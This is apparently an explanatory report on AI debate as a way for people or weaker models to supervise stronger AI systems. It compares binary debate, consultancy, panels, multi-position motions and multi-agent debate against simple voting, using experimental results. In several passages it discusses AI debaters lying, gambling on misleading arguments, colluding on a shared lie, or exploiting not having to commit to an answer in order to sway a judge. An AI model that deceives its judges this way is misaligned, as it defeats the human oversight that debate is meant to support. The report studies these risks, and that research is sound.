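# Debate formats with more than two positions: multi-agent debate, pairwise contests, panels and position maps

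## Positions, debaters and judges: what a format has to settle

In AI debate, AI systems argue about a question, and a judge, either a person or another AI model, decides which of them wins. Its purpose is to help supervise AI systems. Companies train these systems partly on people's ratings of their answers, and those ratings are of little use once the answers become too hard for the raters to check. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed that a second system, as capable as the first, could point out the flaws a rater would miss.

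In their game, two systems see the same question and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit. The judge then reads the exchange and picks a winner, following an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." The game is zero-sum, so in training each system learns to beat the other. The proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie in such a game, which Irving and his co-authors treat as something to test in each setting. OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), a plain-language account of the same idea, compares the debaters to expert witnesses in front of a jury.

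A debater is whoever argues, human or machine, and a position is one distinct answer to the question. A debate is binary when two debaters defend two opposed positions before a judge, as in most experiments. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, on ten scientific and technological developments that few lay people know well. Two copies of the same model, Claude Opus 4.5, each defended one statement in three turns of at most 100 words. Human judges picked the true statement 41.3% of the time before they read the debate and 57.6% of the time afterwards. They started below the 50% expected from guessing (the experiment deliberately included many people with mistaken beliefs) and finished somewhat above it. Results for AI judges were mixed. GPT-5.2 improved from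 about 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 dropped from about 85% to 79%, a fall that could be noise.

### The adviser whom nobody opposes

To find out whether debate adds anything, researchers usually compare it with consultancy, in which one adviser argues for one answer and nobody argues back. In most versions the judge can question the adviser. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept a single model's answer is in this situation, so the comparison has some practical interest. In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, human accuracy changed little with consultancy (51.3% before, 48.8% after).

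Consultancy is probably a weak baseline, though, as *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) acknowledges, because experimenters typically make the consultant argue for the wrong answer half the time. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) removed this handicap by letting the consultant defend its own answer. Adding a critic still helped the judge in three of five model pairings, on programming and logic problems, and made no difference in the other two.

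*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) tested a "double consultancy", in which two consultants never see each other's arguments, and found that it closed most of the gap between debate and ordinary consultancy. Elasky and colleagues cut the rebuttals from their debates and found no measurable change in how well the judge did. These results suggest that a good part of debate's advantage over a lone adviser may come from giving the judge a second, independent view, so it matters whose views the judge hears.

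### A question with four answers

Take the question of what a government owes people who will live 200 years from now, and suppose that four answers are on the table:

- **Position A:** they count equally with people alive today.
- **Position B:** they count, but at a discount.
- **Position C:** the government's only duty to them is to avoid doing them grave harm.
- **Position D:** the government owes nothing to people who may never exist.

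Even a single position on this list can cover different views. If the discount rate in B is 1% a year, a harm 200 years away counts for about a seventh as much as the same harm today, and at 2% it counts for about a fiftieth. Whoever draws up the list has to decide whether those are one position or two.

A two-sided debate can split these four positions in different ways. The question "Do future people count equally?" puts A against the other three, while "Does the government owe them anything?" puts D against the other three. A judge who holds C will answer no to the first question and yes to the second without having changed her mind. The organiser can also stage a debate between the two extremes, A and D, but then nobody argues for B or C.

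This is one way to produce false balance, which means presenting positions as equal, or as the only ones, when the reasons or the range of views people hold do not warrant it. The term comes from criticism of journalism. As the linguist Deborah Tannen put it, "most issues have more than two sides – and some have only one." Tannen (2013), in *The Argument Culture*, describes a television programme that would invite the historian Deborah Lipstadt to discuss her book on Holocaust denial only if she appeared alongside deniers. That format added a second side when the evidence supported only one. Staging A against D makes the opposite mistake, because it leaves out two answers that a reasonable person might hold.

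Experiments have measured the first mistake. Koehler (2016), in *Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, showed people a table of how many critics had liked, half-liked or disliked a film, and asked them to estimate its overall score. Some of them also read excerpts from the most positive and most negative reviews, labelled as such. The excerpts should have made no difference, since everyone had the full count, yet the people who read them gave estimates that differed less between acclaimed and mediocre films. Koehler notes that the effect was not large. It was largest when readers had to rate each excerpt before estimating the film's score. A debate judge's task is probably closest to that version of the experiment, because a judge also has to attend closely to two opposed voices.

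Cook, Lewandowsky and Ecker (2017), in *Neutralizing misinformation through inoculation*, found something similar with a mock news article that set climate scientists beside contrarians. Its readers estimated scientific agreement on human-caused warming at 63.5%, against 68.9% among people who had not read it (the usual estimate of the real figure is 97%). The article had no significant effect on readers' own acceptance of climate change or support for climate policy. Readers who learned the 97% figure before reading the article put agreement at 86.1%, so telling people about the spread of opinion in advance seems to help a good deal, even if Koehler's table of counts did not fully cancel the effect of the two vivid voices.

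These findings concern what people think experts believe. Neither experiment asked anybody for a verdict on a moral question, and applying the results from newspaper readers to debate judges is a guess. Still, one explanation that Koehler offers but does not test might apply to judges too. Two conflicting comments may lead readers to divide opinion into two halves and then drift towards the midpoint. A judge who did that after hearing A against D would settle on a middle view that no debater had defended or attacked. She might take it for B. She would be unlikely to arrive at C, which does not lie between "equal weight" and "no weight" because it replaces the weighing with a single prohibition.

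### Four numbers that people run together

Every debate format has to set the number of positions, debaters, distinct models behind those debaters, and judges. Each number can change while the others stay the same, so the term "two-sided debate" doesn't specify how many answers are being considered.

The number of positions in a debate need not match the number of debaters. The best-known example in the 2018 proposal is the question of where to go on holiday, which has as many possible answers as there are destinations. Alice says Alaska, and Bob says Bali, which is warmer. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that the expedited service takes only two weeks. Irving and colleagues argue that two debaters are enough here, provided that the judge can rank any pair of destinations and both debaters play perfectly. Alice has to open with the best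 place, because otherwise Bob can name a better one and win. The judge hears about only two places, but Bob could have named any of the others. Alice also can't switch from Alaska to Hawaii partway through; if she does, she loses, because Bali was a sufficient answer to Alaska. The rules also allow both debaters to give the same answer from the start, in which case there are two debaters and one position.

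A format can also add debaters without adding answers. One variant in the same proposal brings in a fresh pair at every step, so a ten-step debate has twenty debaters but may still concern the same two destinations. This is attractive because the seventh speaker has no stake in defending a lie told by the second. However, the judge must decide whether a single statement in the middle of an argument was good, which can be much harder than deciding who won overall, just as an amateur can tell who won a game of Go without knowing which move lost it.

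The number of distinct models is the easiest to overlook. Irving and colleagues sensibly favour two copies of one model, because if Alice were much stronger than Bob, she could tell lies that he couldn't expose. But suppose a government department puts the question about future people to five copies of one model and all five defend position B. The department has five debaters but only one position and one model. Since the copies share their training, they are likely to share their blind spots, so the fifth copy adds much less than a fifth independent adviser would.

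The number of judges can vary independently of the number of positions and debaters. The 2018 proposal suggested a majority vote of several judges to counter individual bias. Carro and colleagues kept to two debaters and two statements but tested groups of three to seven judges. A weighted vote worked best for human judges, raising accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%, but none of the group procedures significantly improved accuracy for AI judges.

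### Two meanings of "round-robin"

In the literature on AI debate, a "round-robin" is a discussion in which the debaters speak one after another, each having seen what the earlier speakers said in the same round. A clearer name is a turn-taking protocol. In a simultaneous protocol, by contrast, all the debaters answer at once and see one another's answers only after the round ends. Elasky and colleagues use "round-robin discussion" more loosely for multi-agent debate in general, the family of methods in which several models answer, read one another's answers, revise and then usually vote.

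In a round-robin sports tournament, everybody plays everybody. The equivalent in debate, which this report calls an all-pairs contest, has each position meet every other position, two at a time. Four debaters in a turn-taking protocol produce one conversation with four speeches a round, whereas an all-pairs contest among *n* positions takes *n*(*n* − 1)/2 separate debates, which is six for positions A to D and fifteen with two more positions. Carro and colleagues allowed up to 600 words per debate, so six debates at that length would total up to 3,600 words. A panel, whose members each speak for an assigned standpoint, can follow either a turn-taking or a simultaneous protocol.

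### Accuracy, steering and the judge's burden

Each of these formats can be tested by asking whether it leads the judge to the right answer, whether anything other than the reasons can change the verdict, and how much the judge has to read, compare and remember.

The second test concerns steering, which means moving a verdict by anything except the merit of the arguments, such as the order of speakers, the framing of the question, the choice of participants or the number of voices. The two ways of asking about future people, above, would steer a judge by framing. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) reports that politically loaded wording shifted the stance AI models expressed while the underlying question stayed the same, and that it reversed the direction of support for some models. Those models were answering questions, not judging debates, but an AI judge also works from a question that somebody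 has worded. Carro and colleagues addressed speaker order by choosing a simultaneous protocol, because earlier work had found that judges can lean towards whoever speaks second.

Protecting against steering often gives the judge more work. Irving and colleagues suggest playing each debate twice, with the roles reversed, to cancel the advantage of speaking first or second, but they note that this doubles what the judge has to absorb. The all-pairs contest among A, B, C and D would then require twelve debates.

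Accuracy is the hardest of the three to define. Researchers can measure it when they have an answer key, so they choose questions that have one, such as whether a statement about technology is true or whether a program passes its tests. Elasky and colleagues describe it as a hypothesis that their findings carry over to fields without such checks. The question about future people has no answer key, and the obvious substitutes measure something else. Agreement with most philosophers or voters measures popularity, and a judge's confidence after the debate measures persuasion. Irving and colleagues propose asking the judge for an opinion after successive statements to see whether it settles. This is a useful check on the procedure, but a judge can settle on a bad answer.

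The right result may also be no verdict. In the holiday game, Alice can argue that Alaska and Bali are too different to rank, and the judge should reward her if she makes the case. Somebody could argue the same about A and C, but an experiment that scores only right and wrong answers couldn't record that result. Irving and colleagues thought it easy to believe that debate works for telling cats from dogs and still doubt that it works for complex moral questions. They suggested a more modest experiment that would take a subject on which people's unaided answers are prone to a known bias, lengthen the debate one step at a time, and test whether the bias shrinks.

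## The case for two sides

The argument for holding a debate between two sides, even on a question with many answers, has three premises. First, in a zero-sum game, each of two debaters gains by exposing the other's errors. Second, the judge has only one comparison to make. Third, pairwise comparisons are enough to settle a question with many answers. If all three are true, a third debater adds little except more for the judge to read.

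### Each debater gains by exposing the other

In a zero-sum debate between two players, neither can rely on someone else's work or form an alliance. One player's loss is the other's gain, so if Bob finds a flaw in Alice's argument, he gets the whole benefit. If a third debater, Carol, takes part, she benefits from Bob's work without doing any of it. She might also gain by joining Alice in attacking Bob.

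Irving and colleagues argue that rewarding both debaters whenever both are honest would be worse than keeping them opposed, because nobody has a definition of honesty to base the reward on, and two debaters who both gain from looking honest could agree on the same lie. The drawback of keeping them opposed is that the game rewards winning, and truth matters only as far as the judge can recognise it. A debater who expects to lose may even gamble on a misleading argument, much as a Go player who is behind starts a big fight, since a heavy defeat is no worse than a narrow one.

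So it is an empirical question whether the debater with the right answer has the advantage. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested this with comprehension questions about science-fiction stories that the judges were not allowed to read. Two copies of a model had the full story and argued for different answers over three rounds. They could quote from the story, and a software tool marked which quotations were genuine. AI judges were right 48% of the time on their own, 54% with a consultant and 76% with a debate. For human judges the figures were 60%, 78% and 88%.

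Judges of debates became more accurate as the models were made more persuasive, while judges of consultancies became less accurate. One way to make the models more persuasive was to generate up to 16 versions of an argument and keep the one that another model rated most convincing. In debates, the extra skill helped the debater with the right answer more than the opponent, which supports the first premise.

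The result depended on the quotations, though. Khan and colleagues expect that without them, a debater with the wrong answer could invent a different story without the judge knowing. Quotations cannot settle some questions, such as whether a government should discount the interests of people 200 years away. The debaters also were not trained by playing the game repeatedly, so the experiment shows how models argue when told to win, but not what they would learn from training with that incentive.

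### The judge makes one comparison

Comparing two answers is often easier than grading one in isolation, and the 2018 proposal narrows the task further. A debater needs to refute only one of the opponent's points, whereas competitive debaters lose marks for leaving a point unanswered. This rule suits a mathematical proof, where one bad step invalidates the whole, better than it suits the question about future people. The case for discounting might rest partly on our ignorance of what those people will need and partly on the chance that they will be richer than us, and refuting one reason would not refute the other. Irving and colleagues suggest that a debater could summarise the balance of reasons and let the opponent challenge any part of the summary. They think this works perfectly when the reasons simply add up, but are unsure about other cases.

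One comparison is also of little use if the judge has already made up her mind. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half sceptical, to judge whether specific claims were true. Mainstream views don't guarantee right answers, since someone who believes in masks may still misjudge the claim that homemade cloth masks block less than surgical ones.

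Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy barely changed it (61.4% before, 60.0% after). Among mainstream judges, final accuracy was 15.2 percentage points higher with debate than with consultancy. Among sceptics the difference was 4.7 points, which could be due to chance. Much of the benefit for the mainstream group came from fewer switches from a correct to an incorrect answer, which happened in 8.6% of debates and 22.9% of consultancies. Rahman and colleagues tested climate claims only with AI judges, so their evidence about people is limited to COVID-19 claims.

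Consultancy was a weak baseline here, as in most such experiments, so comparing debate with a judge who gets no help is a harder test. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* made that comparison on nine sets of questions, with 128 questions from each. Debate beat consultancy on all nine. It also beat the unaided judge when the debaters could read an article that the judge couldn't see. When the judge had the same information as the debaters, as in mathematics and logic, the results were mixed, and weaker judges gained little or nothing from the debate.

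The experiment by Elasky and colleagues may help to explain this. Their judges also saw all the material for each task. The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver has to infer a rule from a few coloured grids. In the three pairings of models where a critic helped, it raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points on a measure that averages performance on right and wrong answers. Most of the gain came from judges endorsing fewer wrong answers.

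Those pairings differed from the others in that the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In one pairing that gained nothing, judges who reached a correct verdict had done their own checking in 67–82% of cases without a critic, but in only 16–31% with one. They had begun to summarise the critic's testimony instead. Because they studied only five pairings, Elasky and colleagues treat this explanation of the gains as a hypothesis.

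They also gave some judges of programming problems a second consultant instead of a critic, but this did not close the gap with debate. The 2024 self-play study had found that two consultants closed most of the gap on a different task, so the question is open. If the newer result holds, a judge needs someone to check the answer, and a second advocate is a poor substitute.

It is harder to see how a judge would check arguments in a moral debate. She can run a program or test a rule against a grid. She can examine an argument about future people for consistency, but she can't test it the way she can test a program.

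### From many answers to two

The holiday example already illustrated the third premise, which has a simple mathematical form. Write *H*(*x*, *y*) = 1 if the judge, after hearing about answers *x* and *y*, prefers *x*. Alice speaks first and Bob replies, so Alice can be sure of winning if

∃*x* ∀*y*: *H*(*x*, *y*) = 1

In words, there is some answer *x* that the judge prefers to every alternative *y* that Bob might name. When the judge's preferences run in a circle, Bob can respond to any opening answer with one the judge prefers. This becomes a serious problem when someone tries to combine many binary debates.

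Irving and colleagues tried the reduction on a question with ten possible answers: which digit does a handwritten image show? Their judge, a small neural network, received only six pixels of each image. When the pixels were random, it identified the right digit 59.4% of the time. In the debates, one debater claimed the true digit and the other a false one. They took turns revealing pixels, and the judge chose between the two claims. The honest debater won 88.9% of the time, even though the liar could choose the most effective of the nine false digits. When the liar didn't have to name a digit in advance, and won if the judge settled on any wrong one, the honest debater's win rate fell to 74.4%. With four pixels, it fell from 85.2% to 59.7%. At least for digits, then, making both sides commit to a single answer helped the honest debater a great deal.

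Most later experiments reduced the options to two before the debate began. Khan and colleagues kept the correct answer to each question and the most tempting wrong one. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* kept the correct answer and a random wrong one. The researchers had an answer key, so they could always keep the correct answer. Someone who cuts A, B, C and D down to two without a key may throw out the best answer before anyone has argued for it.

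Elasky and colleagues used two debaters without forcing a choice between two answers. Their proposer could write any program, and the critic could agree or disagree with it. If both endorsed a correct program, both won, and if both endorsed a faulty one, both lost. Some of the best recent evidence for having two debaters therefore comes from a game that is not zero-sum. The verdict still concerns only one answer, though. If the proposer defends B and the judge rejects it, she learns that B is wrong but not whether to prefer A, C or D.

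### Two motions about the same four positions

Debate organisers usually put a motion to the judge, and when there are four positions, the motion determines which of them are on the same side. For example, a judge might have thought about the government's duties to future people and still be unsure. She gives A (equal weight) a 30% chance of being right, B (a discount) 27%, C (only a duty to avoid grave harm) 23% and D (no duty) 20%.

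| Motion | In favour | Against | Her confidence in the motion |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Future people count equally" | A | B, C, D | 30% |
| "We owe future people something" | A, B, C | D | 80% |

She rejects the first motion and accepts the second, as a judge who holds C would. A finance ministry that wanted to cut spending on flood defences could truthfully announce that the judge had rejected equal treatment for future generations, and an environmental group could truthfully announce that she had upheld our duty to them. Her favourite of the four positions is A, which lost the first debate by a wide margin.

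A different motion can divide the positions differently. "The government should weigh future people's interests against ours" puts A and B on one side and C and D on the other. There are 2<sup>*n*−1</sup> − 1 ways to split *n* positions into two camps, which makes seven for four positions and 31 for six, and whoever words the motion picks one of them.

Two-sided debate can also put incompatible positions on the same side. The speaker against "Future people count equally" can argue in one speech that people who may never exist have no claims on us, and in the next that their claims shrink by 1% a year. These arguments contradict each other, but both count against A. The liar who never had to name a handwritten digit had much the same freedom. Ethics is very different from recognizing digits, but the advantage of not having to commit to a position seems likely to carry over.

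### Judges that stop being neutral

A judge could resist all this by refusing to take a side when the question doesn't warrant it. Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025), in *Arbiters of Ambivalence*, tested whether AI models do this. They collected questions on which people disagree, from moral dilemmas to whether live music is more enjoyable than recorded music. In one dilemma, a virus threatens four patients with paralysis, and a procedure would save them but paralyse the patient who donates bone marrow.

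Five models answered these questions directly, with "debatable" or a similar reply among the options. Each model also judged pairs of short statements, one for and one against, and three-round debates between two copies of itself. A judge could always declare a tie. The table gives the share of neutral verdicts on a set of 43 moral dilemmas.

| Model | Answering directly | Judging two statements | Judging a debate |
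|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84% | 39% | 30% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 40% | 3% | 1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 47% | 1% | 5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74% | 3% | 53% |
| Mistral 7B | 79% | 14% | 19% |

All five models became less neutral when they judged. However, the smaller Llama model recovered most of its neutrality after a debate, and on some other kinds of question it was more neutral after a debate than when it answered directly.

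The drop seems to come from having to compare two sides, not from the debating itself. Across ten sets of questions and five models, judges declared more ties after a debate than after reading two short statements in 45 of 50 cases. Four of the five exceptions were in the two sets of moral dilemmas, so debate may help least with moral questions, where neutrality matters most.

A tie also means something different from "debatable". A judge can think a question is open and still find that one side argued it better, and the instructions for judging the short statements covered qualities such as depth and relevance. Some of the neutrality in direct answers came from having an explicit neutral option. Without one, GPT-4o stayed neutral on only 30% of the same dilemmas. Radharapu and colleagues accept that neutrality isn't always the right response to disagreement. These models are also old, so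 the exact percentages probably won't describe current ones.

The study is also limited because each question came with exactly two stances. Radharapu and colleagues chose this format because it made neutrality easier to measure, but a judge who thought both stances were wrong and a third answer was right could not say so.

### Better motions, or more of them

A defender of binary debate can reply that all this is an argument against bad motions. One remedy is to drop the motion and let the debaters name their own answers, as in the 2018 game. Alice could then defend C and Bob could reply with B. This is the most faithful version of the argument for two sides, and it removes the organiser's power to pick the alliances. But it relies on debaters who can find the answer the judge would prefer to all others. If neither thinks of C, the judge won't hear of it.

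Another remedy is to give each position its own motion, such as "A is right" or "B is right". This works for a judge who firmly holds one of the four positions. But our undecided judge would reject every motion, because she thinks each position is more likely wrong than right.

A series of motions, each splitting the positions that remain, does better, but the order of the motions can change the winner even when the judge's opinions stay the same. Suppose the organiser first asks whether we owe future people anything. The judge says yes (80% against 20%). She then says we should weigh their interests against ours rather than only avoid doing them grave harm (57% against 23%), and weigh them equally rather than at a discount (30% against 27%), so A wins. If the organiser instead starts by asking whether future people count equally, the judge says no (70% against 30%), which eliminates A. She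 then agrees that we owe them something, prefers a discount to a bare prohibition on grave harm, and ends up at B.

The best fix is probably to ask the judge how confident she is in each motion, instead of asking for a yes or a no. Three motions, taken in any order, are then enough to recover her view of all four positions. If she gives 30% to "equally", which covers only A, then A has 30%. If she gives 57% to "weigh their interests", which covers A and B, then B has 27%. If she gives 80% to "something", which covers A, B and C, then C has 23% and D has the remaining 20%.

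This requires more of the judge than a verdict does. Her probabilities have to stay consistent across debates, even though she hears new arguments in each one, and they have to match how often she is right. The evidence on whether judges' probabilities do match is mixed. The human judges in Khan and colleagues' debates were somewhat underconfident, while those in Rahman and colleagues' were overconfident, especially when they claimed to be more than 80% sure. The arithmetic also works only because somebody listed A, B, C and D before wording the first motion, and the percentages would still have added up to 100 if that list had left out C.

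## Several language models debating, compared with a simple vote

Multi-agent debate doesn't require a motion or assigned sides, so models can discuss a question with four possible answers and keep all four open until they vote. On questions with known answers, discussion has usually added little to a simple vote among models that answer separately, although the hope is that it helps them do better.

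### How the procedure works

The standard version of multi-agent debate comes from *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023). Suppose three copies of a model have to work out 4 + 7 × 3 + 10 − 12 ÷ 6.

1. Each copy answers alone. Two of them get 33. The third adds 4 and 7 before multiplying and gets 41.
2. A program pastes the other two replies, including the working, into each copy's next prompt and asks for a revised answer.
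3. Each copy keeps its answer or changes it. The third may notice its mistake and switch to 33, but one of the others may equally switch to 41.
4. After a fixed number of rounds, the program counts the latest answers and returns the most common one.

In the basic format, the debaters vote on the answer themselves, without an outside judge, and nobody rewards them for winning. Unlike Alice in the holiday game, they may change their answers, and they are supposed to if they spot their own mistakes. The survey *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (2026) describes other versions in which a designated model judges the arguments, as well as versions that use weighted votes or, for numerical answers, plain averages.

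Du and colleagues used three debaters and two rounds. On 100 problems from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school maths questions, a single model got 77 right, a vote among several answers got 81 and the debate got 85. The four-problem difference between the debate and the vote could easily be luck. They also found that debaters sometimes agreed on a wrong answer.

Later researchers were more sceptical. Smit and colleagues found in *Should we be going MAD?* (2024) that multi-agent debate did no better than advanced methods for a single model and was sensitive to its settings. Choi, Zhu and Li cite this work in *Debate or Vote* (2025).

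### Five debaters against five votes

Multi-agent debate combines having several answers with letting the models discuss them, and Choi and colleagues set out to separate the two. They gave five copies of a model the same questions, then either counted the opening answers or let the copies debate for two, three or five rounds before counting. In the fully connected debate, every copy read every other copy's latest answer. In a sparse version, each copy read only some of the others' answers, and in a centralised version, one copy collected the answers and wrote the new one.

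They used seven sets of questions. One had 100 sums like the example above, and another had 300 problems from GSM8K. Two came from exams in medicine and formal logic. The rest asked the model to pick the best continuation of a passage, answer commonsense questions, or say which of two chatbot replies people had preferred. The table gives the average accuracy across all seven.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
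|---|---|---|
| One model alone | 72.05% | 62.03% |
| Fully connected debate, two rounds | 73.77% | 69.29% |
| Fully connected debate, five rounds | 70.50% | 67.61% |
| Sparse debate, two rounds | 73.30% | 69.90% |
| Centralised debate, two rounds | 65.51% | 60.94% |
| Vote with no debate | 76.91% | 72.42% |

The vote had the best average with both models and needed only five answers, while a fully connected two-round debate needs fifteen. Extending the fully connected debate from two rounds to five lowered its averages. Choi and colleagues write that debate consistently beat the single model, but in their own results the centralised debates averaged below it with both models, as did the longer fully connected debates with Qwen.

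With Qwen, the vote's higher average came from two of the seven test sets. The vote got 99% of the sums right, against 76% for the fully connected two-round debate, and 94% of GSM8K, against 89%. On the other five sets taken together, that debate was slightly ahead, at 70.3% against 69.1%. With Llama, the vote led by a little over one point on the same five. It is therefore safer to conclude that a vote does about as well as a debate than that it does better.

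A few extra tests on more capable models support this. With Qwen's 32-billion-parameter model, the vote and the best debates scored within half a point of each other on both sets of questions. With three copies of GPT-4, the vote and a one-round debate differed by at most a point on each of four sets.

The method used to extract final answers from the models' text can change whether debate or voting scores higher. Choi and colleagues asked each copy of the model to put its final answer in a fixed format. With Qwen on GSM8K, the vote then scored 94.0% and the debate 88.7%. With the extraction method from Du and colleagues' work, the vote scored 67.0% and the debate 75.3%. Extraction rules like theirs can mark a correct answer wrong because they fail to find it in the text, so some of the early enthusiasm for debate may have come from a formatting problem.

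Debates are also harder to score than single replies, because a debater often quotes the others' answers before giving its own. A program that takes the first answer in a reply may credit the debater with one it goes on to reject, so Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026), in *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, took the last.

### Why discussion may not help on average

Choi and colleagues also offer a mathematical explanation, in which a debater's opinion is a set of weights, one for each possible answer. A debater with weights (4, 3, 3) gives the first answer with probability 4/10 and each of the others with probability 3/10. After every round, the debater adds one to an answer's weight for each debater that gave that answer, including itself.

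Take five debaters with these weights, and suppose that the first answer is right. On average, 5 × 0.4 = 2 of them will name it. Each debater's weight on the right answer then rises from 4 to 6, on average, while its total weight rises from 10 to 15:

(4 + 2) / 15 = 0.4

The debater is exactly as likely to be right as before. The same thing happens with other numbers. If a debater has total weight *S*, gives the right answer with probability *p*, and hears *n* answers from debaters who are right with the same average probability, its expected new probability is

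(*Sp* + *np*) / (*S* + *n*) = *p*

Mathematicians call a quantity like this a martingale. The usual example is a gambler's money in a fair game, which goes up and down but doesn't grow on average. The debaters' belief in the right answer also goes up and down in individual debates. If all five happen to name that answer, each one's belief in it rises to 9/15, or 0.6, and if none does, it drops to 4/15, or about 0.27.

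A vote can do better than the average voter. If the same five debaters vote without any discussion, and a random draw settles ties, they choose the right answer about 45% of the time, compared with 40% for one debater alone. With 300 independent voters, the figure is about 96%. Choi and colleagues prove the general result: as long as the right answer is the most likely one, even by a small margin, the vote's chance of success approaches certainty as the number of voters grows. (If a wrong answer is the most likely, extra voters make the group more reliably wrong.)

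The martingale theorem concerns the average debater, so it doesn't strictly rule out that debate could improve the vote. In this example, however, five debaters who exchange answers once and then vote are right about 44% of the time, slightly less often than if they had voted without the exchange.

### When the theorem applies

The calculation requires each debater's belief to equal the average belief of the debaters it hears, including itself. This is always true when identical copies all read one another, but it can fail when they don't. Suppose three identical debaters stand in a line, and the two at the ends hear the middle one but not each other. Each starts with a weight of 1 out of 2 on the correct answer, and only the debater on the left names it. From left to right, their beliefs in the correct answer become 1/2, 2/5 and 1/4. The middle debater hears all three, and its belief is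 now 0.40 while their average is 0.38, so its belief will tend to fall in the next round.

Mixing different models can also break the condition. Choi and colleagues show that a mixed group's pooled belief can still stay the same on average if all the debaters hear one another and start with the same total weight.

The theorem's more important assumption is that debaters count answers and ignore reasons. In the arithmetic example, a reply explaining that multiplication comes before addition would influence the other debaters no more than a bare "41". Discussion is supposed to contribute reasons, so a mathematical model that leaves them out can hardly show a benefit from discussion. The theorem is still a useful baseline, because researchers can check whether real debaters behave as if they were only counting.

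Choi and colleagues tracked the average accuracy of individual debaters from round to round and describe it as essentially flat. This is roughly true in some cases. Qwen's accuracy on medical questions stayed at about 80% for five rounds, but on formal logic it fell from 49% to 40%. On arithmetic problems, the debaters averaged 54% in the first recorded round, although the same model scored 81% when it worked alone. If the solo score is a fair guide to the debaters' opening answers, the first exchange lowered their accuracy a lot before it levelled off.

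*Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) cites, alongside this result, work by Hu and colleagues (2025) that starts from different assumptions. They modelled debate as inference about underlying concepts and proved that it beats a majority vote under certain conditions. *When Debate Helps* (2026) reports that real debates can depart from the neutral pattern, and that they gain more when the opening proposals already contain a correct answer, which leaves more room for improvement.

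### Finding right answers and keeping them

An experiment by Choi and colleagues suggests how much debate could improve if debaters kept their right answers. Whenever a copy of Qwen gave the right answer, they fixed that answer in place while the other copies went on revising. Average accuracy in five-round debates rose to 82.9%, well above the vote's 76.9%. The result shows that debaters often find right answers and then abandon them, but the method isn't usable in practice because it needs the right answer in advance. Choi and colleagues also tested two rules that don't need it: debaters kept their answer when it matched the previous round's majority, or sometimes copied the majority. Both rules improved on ordinary debate and brought the average in two-round debates to about 76%, still just short of the vote.

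Debaters can recognise a right answer only if one of them has proposed it. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, tried to make a right answer more likely to be present by generating ten candidates and starting the debate with the five that differed most. At least one of Qwen's five starting answers was right 79% of the time with random selection and 91% with varied selection. For Llama, the figure rose from 74% to 90%.

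Across more than 26,000 ordinary debates, the variety of the opening answers was barely correlated with how much the debate improved accuracy (0.07 for Qwen and 0.02 for Llama). Debates that started with varied answers beat the vote on most sets of questions, but with both models they lost to it on MMLU, a broad exam-style test. Zhu and colleagues also cite *Multi-LLM Debate* (2024), in which Estornell and Liu showed that a debate among similar models can quickly settle on the answer most of them gave at the start.

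Even with variety, the debaters still need a way to judge which answer to believe. Zhu and colleagues cite Wu and colleagues (2025), who argue that language models, unlike people in groups, struggle to recognise and disregard poor contributions, so errors spread. To address this, Zhu and colleagues had each debater attach a confidence score from 0 to 10 to its answer. They trained the models to give scores that matched how often their answers were right, and to use one another's scores.

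The weights from the earlier example show why this could work. In a typical round, two of the five debaters name the right answer and three name a wrong one. Suppose the debaters who are right are more confident, so their answers count 1.5 each and the wrong ones count 0.5. Belief in the right answer then rises from 0.40 to 7/14.5, or 0.48. If the mistaken debaters are more confident and the weights are reversed, belief falls from 0.40 to 5/15.5, or 0.32. Zhu and colleagues prove that belief in the right answer rises on average, but only by assuming that confidence is correlated with being right. They acknowledge that language models are often overconfident.

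With both changes in place, Qwen scored 93.2% on GSM8K, against 90.8% for the vote and 84.7% for ordinary debate. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, Llama scored 35.2%, against 29.0% for the vote and 31.6% for ordinary debate. These are decent gains, but the comparison favors the improved debate, which used ten candidates, several rounds of revision and extra training, while the vote used five answers from a model without that training. Thirty votes, or five votes from a model with similar training, might have closed the gap.

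### Voting, consensus and the size of the group

The rule that ends the debate can also affect the result. Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues (2025), in *Voting or Consensus?*, compared seven rules. Three required agreement from more than half the debaters, more than two-thirds, or all of them. The other four were voting methods, including ranked ballots and approval voting, in which a debater can support any number of answers. The debaters voted after a discussion, so the experiment doesn't test whether voting could replace discussion.

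With three copies of Llama 3 8B, voting beat consensus by an average of 13.2 points on three reasoning tasks, while consensus beat voting by 2.8 points on three tests of knowledge. Kaesberg and colleagues suggest that voting lets the group explore several lines of reasoning and that consensus catches factual errors. But most of the 13.2-point gap comes from a set of murder mysteries on which voting scored 55% and consensus 28%, apparently because the small model often failed to follow the instructions under consensus. The larger Llama 3 70B did follow them, and the large gain disappeared. On StrategyQA, a set of multi-step yes-or-no questions, voting and consensus differed by only 0.2 points even with the small model.

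Approval voting failed for a more amusing reason. The debaters tended to approve of everything, and 59% of those debates ended without a decision.

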